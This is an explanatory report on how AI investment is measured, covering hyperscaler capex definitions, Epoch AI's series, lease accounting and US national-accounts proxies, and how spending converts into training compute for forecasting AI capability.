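# Measuring AI investment well enough to forecast AI capability

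## What is meant by AI investment, and why do forecasters measure it?

AI investment, in its broadest sense, is the money that investors, companies and governments put into developing artificial intelligence and into the chips, buildings and power it runs on. Forecasters track this money because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, which somebody has to pay for before the model exists. However, there is no agreed data series for AI investment, and published totals for a single year differ by far more than a factor of ten.

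Estimates of AI spending differ widely because they count different things. For 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated $37 billion in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), while the market research company Gartner (2026) estimated $1.76 trillion. Menlo Ventures counted what businesses pay for generative AI models, applications and the software around them, and left out chips and the cost of running models on cloud servers. Gartner counted servers, chips, devices, software and services. Gartner's own figures also vary with what they include. Its total for 2026 is $2.59 trillion, but a separate Gartner forecast (2026) puts that year's spending on AI models and platforms at $64 billion, about a fortieth as much.

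Figures like these sit at different points along a chain of payments, so it helps to walk down the chain.

### Following a dollar

AI investment can mean financing, as when an investor buys new shares in a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Databases of deals record these purchases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on one such database, puts private investment in AI companies worldwide at $344.7 billion in 2025, and the total at $581.7 billion with mergers, minority stakes and public offerings added. Companies will spend some of the money they raise on computing and some on salaries, and will keep some in the bank for a while. In a merger, the buyer's money goes to the old shareholders and need not pay for building anything.

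The developer then spends the dollar, very often on renting computers. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the computers they use, and they record the rent they pay to cloud companies as an operating expense, alongside wages. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, cites press reports that OpenAI paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

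The other parties to that transaction are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (here Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), and the neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Their spending on buildings and servers is called capital expenditure, or capex, which means spending on assets that last more than a year. Public companies report capex every quarter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the five hyperscalers' total for 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars. Epoch AI notes that the filings do not give the portion that went into AI.

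US official statistics record the same step in two separate series. The Census Bureau's series on data-centre construction covers the structures. The servers inside, which account for more of the value, are counted in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for investment in "computers and peripheral equipment", together with ordinary office computers. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on public data about AI, recommends reading these two series alongside capex, because the national accounts (the official statistics used to calculate gross domestic product, GDP) have no line for AI.

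Last, the server assembler pays a chip maker, most often Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a much narrower measure than capex because it excludes land and construction. Nvidia also doesn't name most of the buyers, although Epoch AI (2026) reports from the company's disclosures that four or five customers account for about half of this revenue.

| Payment | In the payer's accounts | Which statistics record it |
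|---|---|---|
| Investor buys shares in a frontier developer | Financial asset | Databases of funding rounds and mergers; GDP leaves it out |
| Frontier developer rents computing | Running cost | The developer's expenses and the cloud company's revenue; in GDP mostly intermediate consumption (goods and services used up in production), which does not count as investment |
| Cloud company pays for a building | Capex | Company filings; Census Bureau construction series |
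| Cloud company buys servers | Capex | Company filings; Bureau of Economic Analysis computer investment; import figures if the servers come from abroad |
| Server maker buys AI chips | Running cost (a component) | Chip makers' revenue; trade figures |

The dollar's actual path is less orderly than the walk. A cloud company usually buys the chips first, with its own or borrowed money, and recovers the cost through rent over several years, so developers have not yet paid most of the rent that corresponds to this year's capex. Money that a cloud company invests in a developer can also come back to it as rent. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and that all three rent computing to it and buy its models.

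### The accounting terms

Whether a payment is investment or running cost depends on who makes it. A chip is an investment for Microsoft, which owns it, and a running cost for OpenAI, which rents it. Leases can count as either, because accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase with borrowed money and an operating lease like rent. Epoch AI's capex series adds new finance leases to cash purchases and leaves out operating leases. When Epoch AI compares capex with the cash that the companies earn, it leaves out finance leases too, since a company that signs one pays little at the time. Both choices suit their purpose, but a forecaster interested in computing capacity would want to include the leases.

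Capex is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while the computing available to train models is a stock, the chips installed and working on a given day. The two can move differently. If capex held at its present level, the stock of computing would still rise for years, as long as companies bought more than they retired, which is to say as long as net investment was positive. Capex is gross investment, which counts everything bought in the year. Net investment subtracts the value that older assets lost over the same year. A company that spends $100 billion while its existing equipment loses $40 billion of value has added $60 billion net. AI chips lose value quickly, so the gap between gross and net investment can be large.

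Announced sums are looser than either. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029, a range too wide to be much use as data. Signed commitments are firmer, but they also far exceed current spending. Anthropic's prospectus shows commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future computing and infrastructure, which would last about 24 years at the pace of its bill for the second quarter of 2026. Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years, and others do not begin until 2028 or later. The total also changes quickly. A month earlier, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported it as $518 billion. Commitments are decent evidence of what a company expects to need, but they don't show that any chips are in place.

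Finally, nominal figures use the dollars of the day, while price-adjusted figures remove the effect of price changes. The adjustment is a few per cent a year for most goods but much larger for AI chips, because a dollar has historically bought roughly 30% more computing each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, spending that grows by 70% in a year buys about 2.2 times as much computing as the year before (1.7 × 1.3). Prices can also rise. Epoch AI reports that hourly rents for AI chips rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, so a rental bill could grow even if the developer used no more computing.

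### From dollars to training compute

Computing work is counted in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training means fitting a model to data, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the time of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers, competes with training for the same chips. More training compute should raise capability because it lets developers train larger models on more data, which has so far improved performance across many kinds of task.

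Chips differ in make and age, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed. A chip rated at twice the speed of an H100 counts as two. Rated speed is a peak figure, so two clusters with the same H100e may do different amounts of useful work. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Fewer were running by then, because chips take time to go into service. If that takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million.

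A forecaster who wants to get from investment to training has to multiply through a chain of terms:

> training compute = spending × AI share × chip share × computing per dollar × frontier developers' share × training share × utilisation × time

Spending is the money that has gone into data centres. Multiplying it by the AI share removes non-AI spending, such as ordinary cloud storage and office equipment, and multiplying by the chip share removes land, buildings and power. Computing per dollar, measured in FLOP per second per dollar, converts the remaining dollars into rated speed. The frontier developers' share is the fraction of that speed that companies such as OpenAI own or rent, and the training share is the fraction of their computing speed that they do not use for inference or experiments. Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. Time is the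 length of the training run in seconds. Multiplying dollars by FLOP per second per dollar and by seconds gives a result in FLOP.

In this formula, "spending" must mean total spending on all chips still in service, because the formula requires a stock and a single year's capex is a flow. If the question concerns one model, the two shares cover only one developer and one training run. As an example of the last terms, 100,000 H100e, each rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% of that rate, need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

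Forecasters can start partway down the chain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) started from OpenAI's spending on research computing between 2018 and 2025, which they pieced together from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They therefore did not need the AI share or the frontier developers' share. They still had to convert dollars into FLOP, and they concede that they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, at what prices and at what utilisation. They then related the result to the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

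In their model, developers use computing both to train AI systems and to run the experiments that produce algorithmic progress, which lets them reach the same capability with less computing. As a result, if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast. When the model uses OpenAI's internal projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028, a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. This result depends on the assumption, which they call contestable, that computing limits algorithmic progress and research labour, human or AI, does not.

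Capex is a useful starting point even with that shortcut available, because frontier developers publish little about their computing, and much of what outsiders know comes from leaks and occasional disclosures. Companies report capex every quarter in legal filings. These figures also cover the supply from which developers rent, and no developer's computing can grow faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely.

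### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The formula has eight terms, and a forecaster knows none of them exactly. The damage is smaller than one might fear, because many forecasts use only growth rates. Suppose that a series M captures a constant fraction b of true spending S:

> M(t) = b × S(t), so M(t+1) / M(t) = S(t+1) / S(t)

The b drops out, so a series that misses half of all AI spending every year still gives the right growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues rely on this when they multiply the expected growth of computing by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to computing growth. Their chart shows two projections starting from visibly different levels, but they call the difference "not material" because only the slope enters the forecast. The same reasoning applies to every term in the chain. For example, a training share that stays at 40% doesn't affect the growth rate of training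 compute, so a forecaster who believes it stays at 60% still gets the right rate.

Trouble starts when b moves:

> M(t+1) / M(t) = [b(t+1) / b(t)] × [S(t+1) / S(t)]

Definitional drift is a change over time in what a series includes, which looks like growth or decline in the thing measured. For example, in September 2025 Gartner (2025) put AI spending for that year at $1.48 trillion, in a table with separate lines for AI smartphones and AI PCs. By May 2026 it had rearranged the categories, and its figure for 2025 was $1.76 trillion. Growth from 2025 to 2026 is 47% if both numbers come from the May table, but 76% if the new 2026 figure is compared with the old 2025 one. When Menlo Ventures removed inference from its definition, it avoided this problem by recalculating 2023 and 2024 on the new basis. But its earlier reports, with the old numbers, are still in circulation.

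A measure of AI investment can drift even if its definition stays the same. Hyperscalers increasingly lease data-centre capacity, and Soto and colleagues warn that capex could understate AI infrastructure by a growing amount as a result. A changing mix of spending has a similar effect. If a company's annual capex rises from $150 billion to $450 billion while the part unrelated to AI stays at $100 billion, the total triples but the AI part grows sevenfold, from $50 billion to $350 billion. A forecaster who used total capex as a proxy for AI spending would miss more than half of that growth.

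A constant error in measured spending still matters for some questions, such as when AI investment will become too large to keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, around 3% of US GDP, and doubted that such growth could continue for long without AI transforming the economy. If true spending were only half the measured figure, it could grow at 70% a year for about sixteen months longer before reaching the same limit.

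## What do the capital spending figures of the largest cloud companies include?

Companies report capital expenditure (capex) more regularly than any other payment in the chain. Accounting rules require them to disclose the cash they pay for property and equipment, but the rules do not define "capital expenditure". The figure an executive gives on an earnings call therefore follows the company's own definition, and the five hyperscalers use at least three different ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's capex rose 30% by one definition and more than 100% by another.

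### What each company counts

All five companies start from the cash they paid during the quarter for property, plant and equipment, including land, buildings, servers and networking gear. Alphabet and Oracle count only this cash, according to Epoch AI's notes on its capex series. Microsoft adds equipment it has received but not yet paid for and the full value of new finance leases. Meta adds only the principal it repays on finance leases during the quarter, which is the part of each payment that reduces the debt.

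Amazon gives its guidance as cash capex. To calculate free cash flow, it subtracts its capital purchases, net of proceeds from property sales and incentives, from its operating cash flow, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

To see how much these definitions differ, suppose a company takes a $10 billion data centre on a ten-year finance lease and repays the principal in equal instalments.

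| Company's definition | What goes into capex | What the lease adds |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cash purchases, unpaid purchases, new finance leases | $10 billion at the start |
| Meta | Cash purchases, principal repaid on finance leases | $1 billion a year for ten years |
| Alphabet, Oracle, Amazon (cash capex) | Cash purchases | Nothing |

Meta's method eventually reaches the same total as Microsoft's, but ten years later. While a company is leasing more each year, its capex under Meta's definition will lag behind the capacity it has acquired. None of the definitions covers buildings on another entity's balance sheet, such as Meta's data centres in Louisiana, which a separate entity owns.

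Unpaid purchases only shift spending from one period to the next, but the amounts can be large. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth yearly review of capex by the cloud business blog Platformonomics, reports that at the end of 2025 Amazon had more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had acquired but not paid for. If capital spending is defined as cash paid, that amount will count as 2026 spending, although the equipment had already arrived.

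### How Epoch AI builds a consistent series

Epoch AI solved this by taking its figures from companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission instead of from earnings calls. Companies attach a machine-readable tag to each number in these filings, and the tags are largely standard, so researchers can extract the same item for different companies. Epoch AI collected the tagged numbers for both parts of its measure, cash purchases and new finance leases, for every quarter from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025.

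All five companies report the cash part of their capital spending every quarter, although Amazon uses a tag with a different name. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet also tag new finance leases directly, but Alphabet has done so only since 2024. In its annual report for 2023, Alphabet described its finance lease costs as not material. Meta and Oracle don't tag new finance leases, so Epoch AI inferred them from the value of the leased assets on the companies' books.

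For Meta, Epoch AI took the change in that value before amortisation, the gradual write-down of an asset over its life. For Oracle, it combined the written-down value with the amortisation. Epoch AI concedes that its approximation may understate new leases. For example, if Meta took on $5 billion of new leases in a quarter when $2 billion of old ones left its books, the series would show only the net increase of $3 billion.

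The figures also have to cover the same periods. Some filings give only a running total for the year so far, so Epoch AI subtracts the previous running total to get the quarter's spending. It calculates the last quarter of a financial year by subtracting the first three from the annual figure. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its quarters coincide with calendar quarters and differ only in name. Oracle's ends in May, so its quarters straddle the calendar ones. Epoch AI assigns each of them to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, so Oracle's spending from September to November 2025 belongs to the fourth quarter of 2025.

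Finally, Epoch AI added up the five companies and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the total, from the second quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025:

> ln C(t) = a + g × t

Here C is quarterly capex, t is time in years, and the yearly growth rate is e^g − 1. The fit gives growth of 72% a year (90% interval 66% to 78%), so capex doubles about every 15 months (90% interval roughly 14 to 16 months).

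The interval is narrow for eleven data points because the points lie close to the line. It does not account for a wrong estimate of Meta's leases or for the choice of starting date, which probably has some effect. Platformonomics shows that Meta and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, both cut their capex in 2023 before raising it steeply, so the line begins at a low point for two of the largest spenders. A forecaster who treats 72% as the normal pace of AI investment is including some recovery from that dip.

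Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that spending on its measure was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected from the trend. This is a weak test of the trend, however, because spending in the previous quarter was already about $5 billion above the trend line, at $140.6 billion. The increase between the two quarters was therefore 11%, which would amount to 52% growth in capex if it continued for a year.

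The most serious gap in the series is operating leases. Epoch AI excludes them because including them is less standard and companies publish less detail about them, and it acknowledges that this understates hyperscalers' investment in capacity. A company could rent the same building and run the same chips in it under a finance lease or an operating lease, but only the finance lease would raise its capex.

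### One quarter at Microsoft

Microsoft's results for April to June 2026 are detailed enough to calculate capex in three ways. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion, cash payments of $35.8 billion for property and equipment, and finance leases of $5.6 billion, mostly for large data-centre sites.

| Definition | Calculation | Capex, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
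| Cash only, as at Alphabet and Oracle | $35.8 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Epoch AI's | $35.8 billion + $5.6 billion | $41.4 billion |
| Microsoft's own | Purchases, paid or unpaid, + new finance leases | $41 billion |

The last two rows differ by $0.4 billion, which would mean that Microsoft paid slightly more in old bills than it added in new ones, although rounding could account for the whole difference. The cash figure is about 14% below Epoch AI's.

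A constant gap of 14% would not distort a growth rate, but Microsoft's gap is far from constant. Capex on Microsoft's definition was $45.2 billion for July to September 2026 (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026), up 30% from $34.9 billion a year earlier (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Cash spending more than doubled over the same period, to $39.4 billion (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026).

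Both growth rates are correct. If cash spending more than doubled, it was below $19.7 billion in the earlier quarter, so at least $15 billion of that quarter's $34.9 billion must have been leases and unpaid purchases. By the third quarter of 2026, leases and unpaid purchases had shrunk to less than $6 billion. Microsoft had moved from leasing towards buying, so a forecaster who looked only at cash would mistake much of that move for growth.

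A change in an accounting estimate also affected Microsoft's expected capex. Since July 2026, the company has assumed that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. Accountants generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover all of its assumed life, but now covers only 60%, so more of Microsoft's future data-centre leases will be operating leases, which it does not count as capex. Microsoft therefore adjusted its expected capex for 2026 to about $175 billion, and told investors that its plans had otherwise not changed.

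This definitional drift also affects Epoch AI's measure. Its definition stays the same but includes finance leases, and Microsoft will now sign fewer of them for the same amount of building. The series will understate growth for about a year from the third quarter of 2026, until both periods in each yearly comparison reflect the new assumption. Adding operating leases would remove the break, but would also bring in leases on shops, offices and warehouses.

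### Why totals for 2025 differ

Platformonomics puts the 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $416 billion, including equipment on finance leases. Epoch AI's total for that year, which also includes Oracle, is nearly $500 billion. The difference of about $80 billion might be Oracle's spending, or one of the totals might be wrong.

Most of this gap comes from the imprecision of "nearly half a trillion". Epoch AI projects $770 billion for 2026 if the trend continues, and dividing by the trend's annual growth factor of 1.72 gives about $448 billion for 2025, though actual spending may have been a little above or below the trend. Using the trend value, the two totals differ by roughly $32 billion, which Oracle's spending and small differences in how leases are treated could plausibly explain.

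The four-company total can also shrink without anyone making a mistake:

| | Capex in 2025, with finance leases | A narrower figure for the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $128 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $89 billion without finance leases |
| Alphabet | $91.5 billion | |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | |
| Total | $416 billion | $381 billion |

*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives Amazon's narrower figure for 2025. This figure is probably cash capex net of sale proceeds and incentives, the measure Amazon uses for free cash flow. Microsoft's narrower figure comes from subtracting the $29 billion of finance leases that Platformonomics found in its total. According to the blog, people who chart AI spending often forget these leases.

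A forecaster may find "hyperscaler capex in 2025" given as anything from about $380 billion to nearly $500 billion. Taking one year's figure from one source and the next year's from another can distort the growth rate. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, which is 72% more than a 2025 figure of $128 billion but only 63% more than one of $134.7 billion. The comparison with $128 billion is better because the $220 billion is a cash figure.

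### How much of it is AI

Amazon is the easiest company to examine because it reports AWS capex separately. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in capex in 2025, or 72%. The other $38 billion went mainly to Amazon's retail business, including its warehouses and trucks, and to a satellite network. Platformonomics considers attributing all of Amazon's capex to AWS the most common error about the company.

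Using Amazon's total capex as a stand-in for spending on its data centres misstates growth as well as the level. In 2025, AWS capex grew by 81% and Amazon's total by 61%, which implies that capex outside AWS grew by only about 26%. The total therefore understates the growth rate of AWS capex by about a quarter, because of the changing mix described earlier.

AWS also stores files and runs websites and databases for its customers, so not all of its capex is for AI. The other companies disclose less detail. Alphabet's capex supports Search, YouTube, its cloud customers and its own AI models, and Platformonomics regards it as the least transparent of the four. In its 2025 results, Meta (2026) attributed its planned capex increase to both its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its core advertising business.

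In advertising and search, AI spending is hard to separate from other spending, even in principle. Meta can use the same kind of chip to choose adverts for Instagram and to train a language model, and a broad definition of AI would count both uses. Only the chips that developers could use for frontier models are relevant to a forecast of frontier capability, and no hyperscaler reports how many of these it has.

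Without a reported figure, one can estimate AI's share of capex from a baseline. Capex reached $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 on Epoch AI's measure, roughly four times its level when GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so the baseline is about $35 billion a quarter. If none of that baseline was for AI, and non-AI spending has stayed the same since, AI accounted for about 75% of capex that quarter. If non-AI spending instead grew by 26% a year, as Amazon's spending outside AWS did in 2025, it would have reached about $66 billion, and AI's share would be 53%.

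Neither assumption is very good. Google was already buying a lot of AI hardware before GPT-4, and cloud companies often replace ordinary servers with AI servers. Both would push the AI share up. But AI agents also need databases, storage and ordinary processors, and it isn't obvious whether those should count as AI spending. An AI share of 50% to 80% seems reasonable for the five companies together.

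### Chips and buildings

Microsoft also discloses how much of its capex goes to short-lived assets, chiefly CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), and how much goes to long-lived assets such as land, buildings and finance leases on data-centre sites. The short-lived share rose from roughly half in July to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft, to about two thirds in April to June 2026. It was about three quarters in July to September 2026, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*.

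In dollars the shift is more striking:

| | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived assets | about $17 billion | about $34 billion | +94% |
| Long-lived assets | about $17 billion | about $11 billion | −35% |
| Microsoft's capex | $34.9 billion | $45.2 billion | +30% |

Spending on processors and other short-lived equipment nearly doubled in a year when total capex rose by 30%. The top row is therefore a better guide for forecasting computing power than total capex, which would have been badly misleading.

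The 94% can mislead for two reasons. First, Microsoft's short-lived spending includes more than AI chips. Some of it covers higher prices for memory and storage, as 陆 reports, so the quantity of equipment grew more slowly than the dollars. Some also goes to replacing worn-out servers and buying processors for ordinary cloud customers, so the short-lived share is an upper limit on the share that goes to AI chips. Second, part of the drop in long-lived assets is an accounting effect, because Microsoft's new assumption about the life of buildings moves some leases out of capex. The drop does not show that Microsoft is building less, and the company opened 24 data centres in the third quarter of 2026.

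Companies can also adjust their spending on the two kinds of asset at different speeds. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts on the July call that processors have relatively short lead times, and that Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed. A company has to start a building long before filling it with chips, so spending on long-lived assets is an early but vague sign of future computing power, while spending on short-lived assets shows up as working capacity within months. That delay has been getting shorter. Microsoft reported that over the financial year it had cut the time between the delivery of new GPUs and their first use by nearly 50% in its largest regions.

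Applying Microsoft's split to the other hyperscalers would be risky. A company that leases most of its buildings under operating leases will show a higher share of chips in its capex than one that builds its own, even if both run the same number of chips.

### Spending in the third quarter of 2026, and guidance

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together reported capex of about $207 billion for July to September 2026. This total excludes Oracle, whose quarters cover different months. The companies define capex differently, and using Microsoft's cash figure instead of the capex figure it reports would lower the total to about $202 billion.

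| Company | Capex, July–Sept 2026 | Guidance for 2026, early in the year | Guidance for 2026, end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | about $180 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | none for the calendar year | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

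Amazon's quarterly figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), Alphabet's from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and Meta's from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026). *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) calculates that the October guidance totals between $720 billion and $740 billion.

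Amazon's net purchases of property and equipment were $210.7 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, the difference between its operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and its free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. The same calculation gives $115.9 billion for the previous twelve months, so purchases rose by 82%. Newsroom America reports that Amazon attributes the increase primarily to AI, but D'Innocenzio points out that the company's full-year guidance covers robots and satellites as well as data centres.

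Guidance has mostly gone up during the year. Amazon raised its figure by 10% in July. Meta's range began at $115–135 billion and had risen to $130–145 billion by its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). In October Meta raised the lower end again. Microsoft is the exception. In October it cut its figure from $175 billion to $170 billion, and the change in lease accounting had already affected the earlier figure.

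Even a company's forecast of its spending over the next three months can be well off. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in July to September 2026 but spent $45.2 billion. Hood said some computing capacity from outside suppliers would arrive later than planned, according to 格隆汇. In the same quarter of 2025, the company spent $34.9 billion after predicting $30 billion. Late deliveries move spending to a later quarter rather than cancel it, so full-year guidance should be more reliable than quarterly guidance.

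Alphabet has the furthest to go to meet its guidance. It needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. That would be 23% to 42% more than its record spending in the third quarter.

If the four companies spend $730 billion, the middle of their combined range, their capex will have grown by about 75% from Platformonomics' total for 2025. The increase would be slightly larger if both years used the same definition, because the 2025 total includes leases that Amazon's and Microsoft's 2026 figures leave out. Spending could also reach Epoch AI's trend of $770 billion for five companies, which would require $30 billion to $50 billion from Oracle's capex and any finance leases that the other companies' guidance omits.

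## How much AI investment shows up in national statistics?

Company filings combine spending from every country where a hyperscaler builds, and private companies don't have to publish them. National accounts record what all buyers in one country, listed or private, spend on buildings and equipment there, so a good official series for AI would solve several of the problems with capex. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has no such series, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) confirms, so economists have to estimate AI investment from broader categories. Their estimates of AI's share of recent US growth range from almost none to more than three fifths, depending on which categories they choose and how they handle imports.

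### The series that stand in for AI

| Series | What it captures | What it misses, or includes by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction (Census Bureau) | Building work | Misses the servers |
| Computers and peripheral equipment (BEA) | Servers and storage | Includes office laptops and printers |
| Software (BEA) | AI software | Includes all other software |
| Research and development (BEA) | Model development | Includes all other research |
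| Communications equipment (BEA) | Data-centre networks | Includes mobile-phone and broadcasting equipment |
| Power facilities | Power supply for data centres | Includes power for everyone else |

The construction series is the cleanest of these, because a data centre is easy to recognise. The Census Bureau samples building projects, and their managers report the value of the work done each month. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), reports that spending rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025. (The annual rate is roughly a quarter's spending multiplied by four.) But the paper estimates that buildings make up only about 30% of data-centre investment, and equipment the other 70%.

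BEA's computer category includes most of that equipment, but it also includes office machines, which news reports can overlook. In the third quarter of 2026, the category grew at a pace that would amount to 37.4% over a full year. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) described this as investment in computers and related equipment, while *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg 2026) called it AI equipment spending. The category also leaves out equipment that companies assemble in-house from purchased parts, so it may miss servers that hyperscalers build for themselves.

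Software investment was roughly three times the size of computer investment in 2025, according to the Bank of Italy paper *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), so including it greatly changes a measure of AI investment. The category covers AI software, but also unrelated programs such as payroll software. Brandsaas and colleagues exclude software because its recent growth probably reflects AI developments other than the running of data centres. A forecaster interested in computing power should exclude it too, since software spending does not buy chips.

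Research and development is an even broader category, but it is the only one that can include training itself. Carpinelli and colleagues give the example of OpenAI training a model on Amazon's cloud. If OpenAI records what it pays to rent the computers as research, it counts in the national accounts as investment in intellectual property instead of a running cost.

### Spending above the trend

To separate data-centre servers from office machines, Brandsaas and colleagues estimate what businesses would have spent on computers anyway. They fit a time trend to spending from 2015 to 2022, just before data-centre construction took off, and extend it to the present. They attribute any spending above the trend to data centres and add construction:

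> data-centre investment = construction + (computer investment − trend)

For example, if businesses spend $250 billion on computers when the trend predicts $150 billion, and another $40 billion on data-centre buildings, estimated data-centre investment is the $100 billion excess plus the $40 billion, or $140 billion. Brandsaas and colleagues found similar trends when they ended the baseline period in 2021 or 2023, so the exact end date matters little.

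Epoch AI uses the same baseline years but extends the trend in computer investment as a share of GDP rather than in dollars. The two baselines can differ increasingly over time. If GDP grows by 6% a year, investment that stays at a constant share of GDP rises by 26% in dollars over four years, whatever its earlier trend in dollars was.

Epoch AI also adds networking equipment. BEA's communications category is too broad for this, so Epoch AI takes the manufacturer Arista's revenue from data-centre switches and divides it by Arista's 19% share of the world market. This gives a world market of about $36 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70% of this, about $25 billion, to the United States, then adds an estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which use a different networking standard.

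The best evidence for the above-trend method is that it agrees with data from outside the national accounts. Epoch AI found that growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely tracks both net US imports of AI processors and the growth of Nvidia's revenue from American customers.

However, Soto and colleagues warn in their Federal Reserve note that these estimates may become less reliable as other trends affect what businesses would have spent without AI. For example, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. An office that buys the same number of laptops as in 2022 may now spend more on them, and the method counts the increase as AI investment. The method can also undercount AI investment. If companies postpone ordinary purchases to pay for AI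 servers, the trend overstates ordinary spending, and the method attributes too little to AI. It also misses AI servers that companies would have bought if the pre-2023 trend had continued.

These errors probably grow as the baseline years recede, but AI spending has so far grown faster. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) applied a 2015–2022 trend to computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction, and found that spending above the trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, or about $440 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. Data-centre investment was about $60 billion a year at the end of 2024. If the baseline was wrong by $10 billion then and is wrong by $40 billion now, the error would have fallen from a sixth of the total to less than a tenth. Baseline errors will matter more when the boom levels off, because a drifting baseline could then look like growth or decline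 in AI investment.

The choice of baseline matters more for the estimated level of AI investment. Spending in Furman's three categories totaled about $840 billion a year, and the method subtracts almost half of that as ordinary spending.

### The import adjustment

GDP measures production inside a country, but investment includes equipment from anywhere. Statisticians correct for this by subtracting imports:

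> GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a cloud company in Virginia buys a $4 million rack of servers assembled in Mexico. Investment and imports both rise by $4 million, and GDP stays the same because its formula subtracts imports. The subtraction only removes an amount that investment already includes, so the import doesn't reduce American production.

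| Purchase | Investment | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million rack assembled abroad | +$4 million | +$4 million | None |
| $4 million rack assembled in the US from $3 million of imported parts | +$4 million | +$3 million | +$1 million |
| $4 million of building work with American labour and materials | +$4 million | None | +$4 million |
| $4 million rack assembled abroad, misclassified as a component | None | +$4 million | −$4 million |

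The last row describes a possible error in the statistics. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest that agencies may misclassify some AI servers as intermediate consumption. Agencies would then subtract the imported servers from GDP without adding them as investment, which would make measured GDP too low.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad, so the price of an imported server includes payment for American design work. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, official statistics may understate American value added if they don't fully record this income as exports of services.

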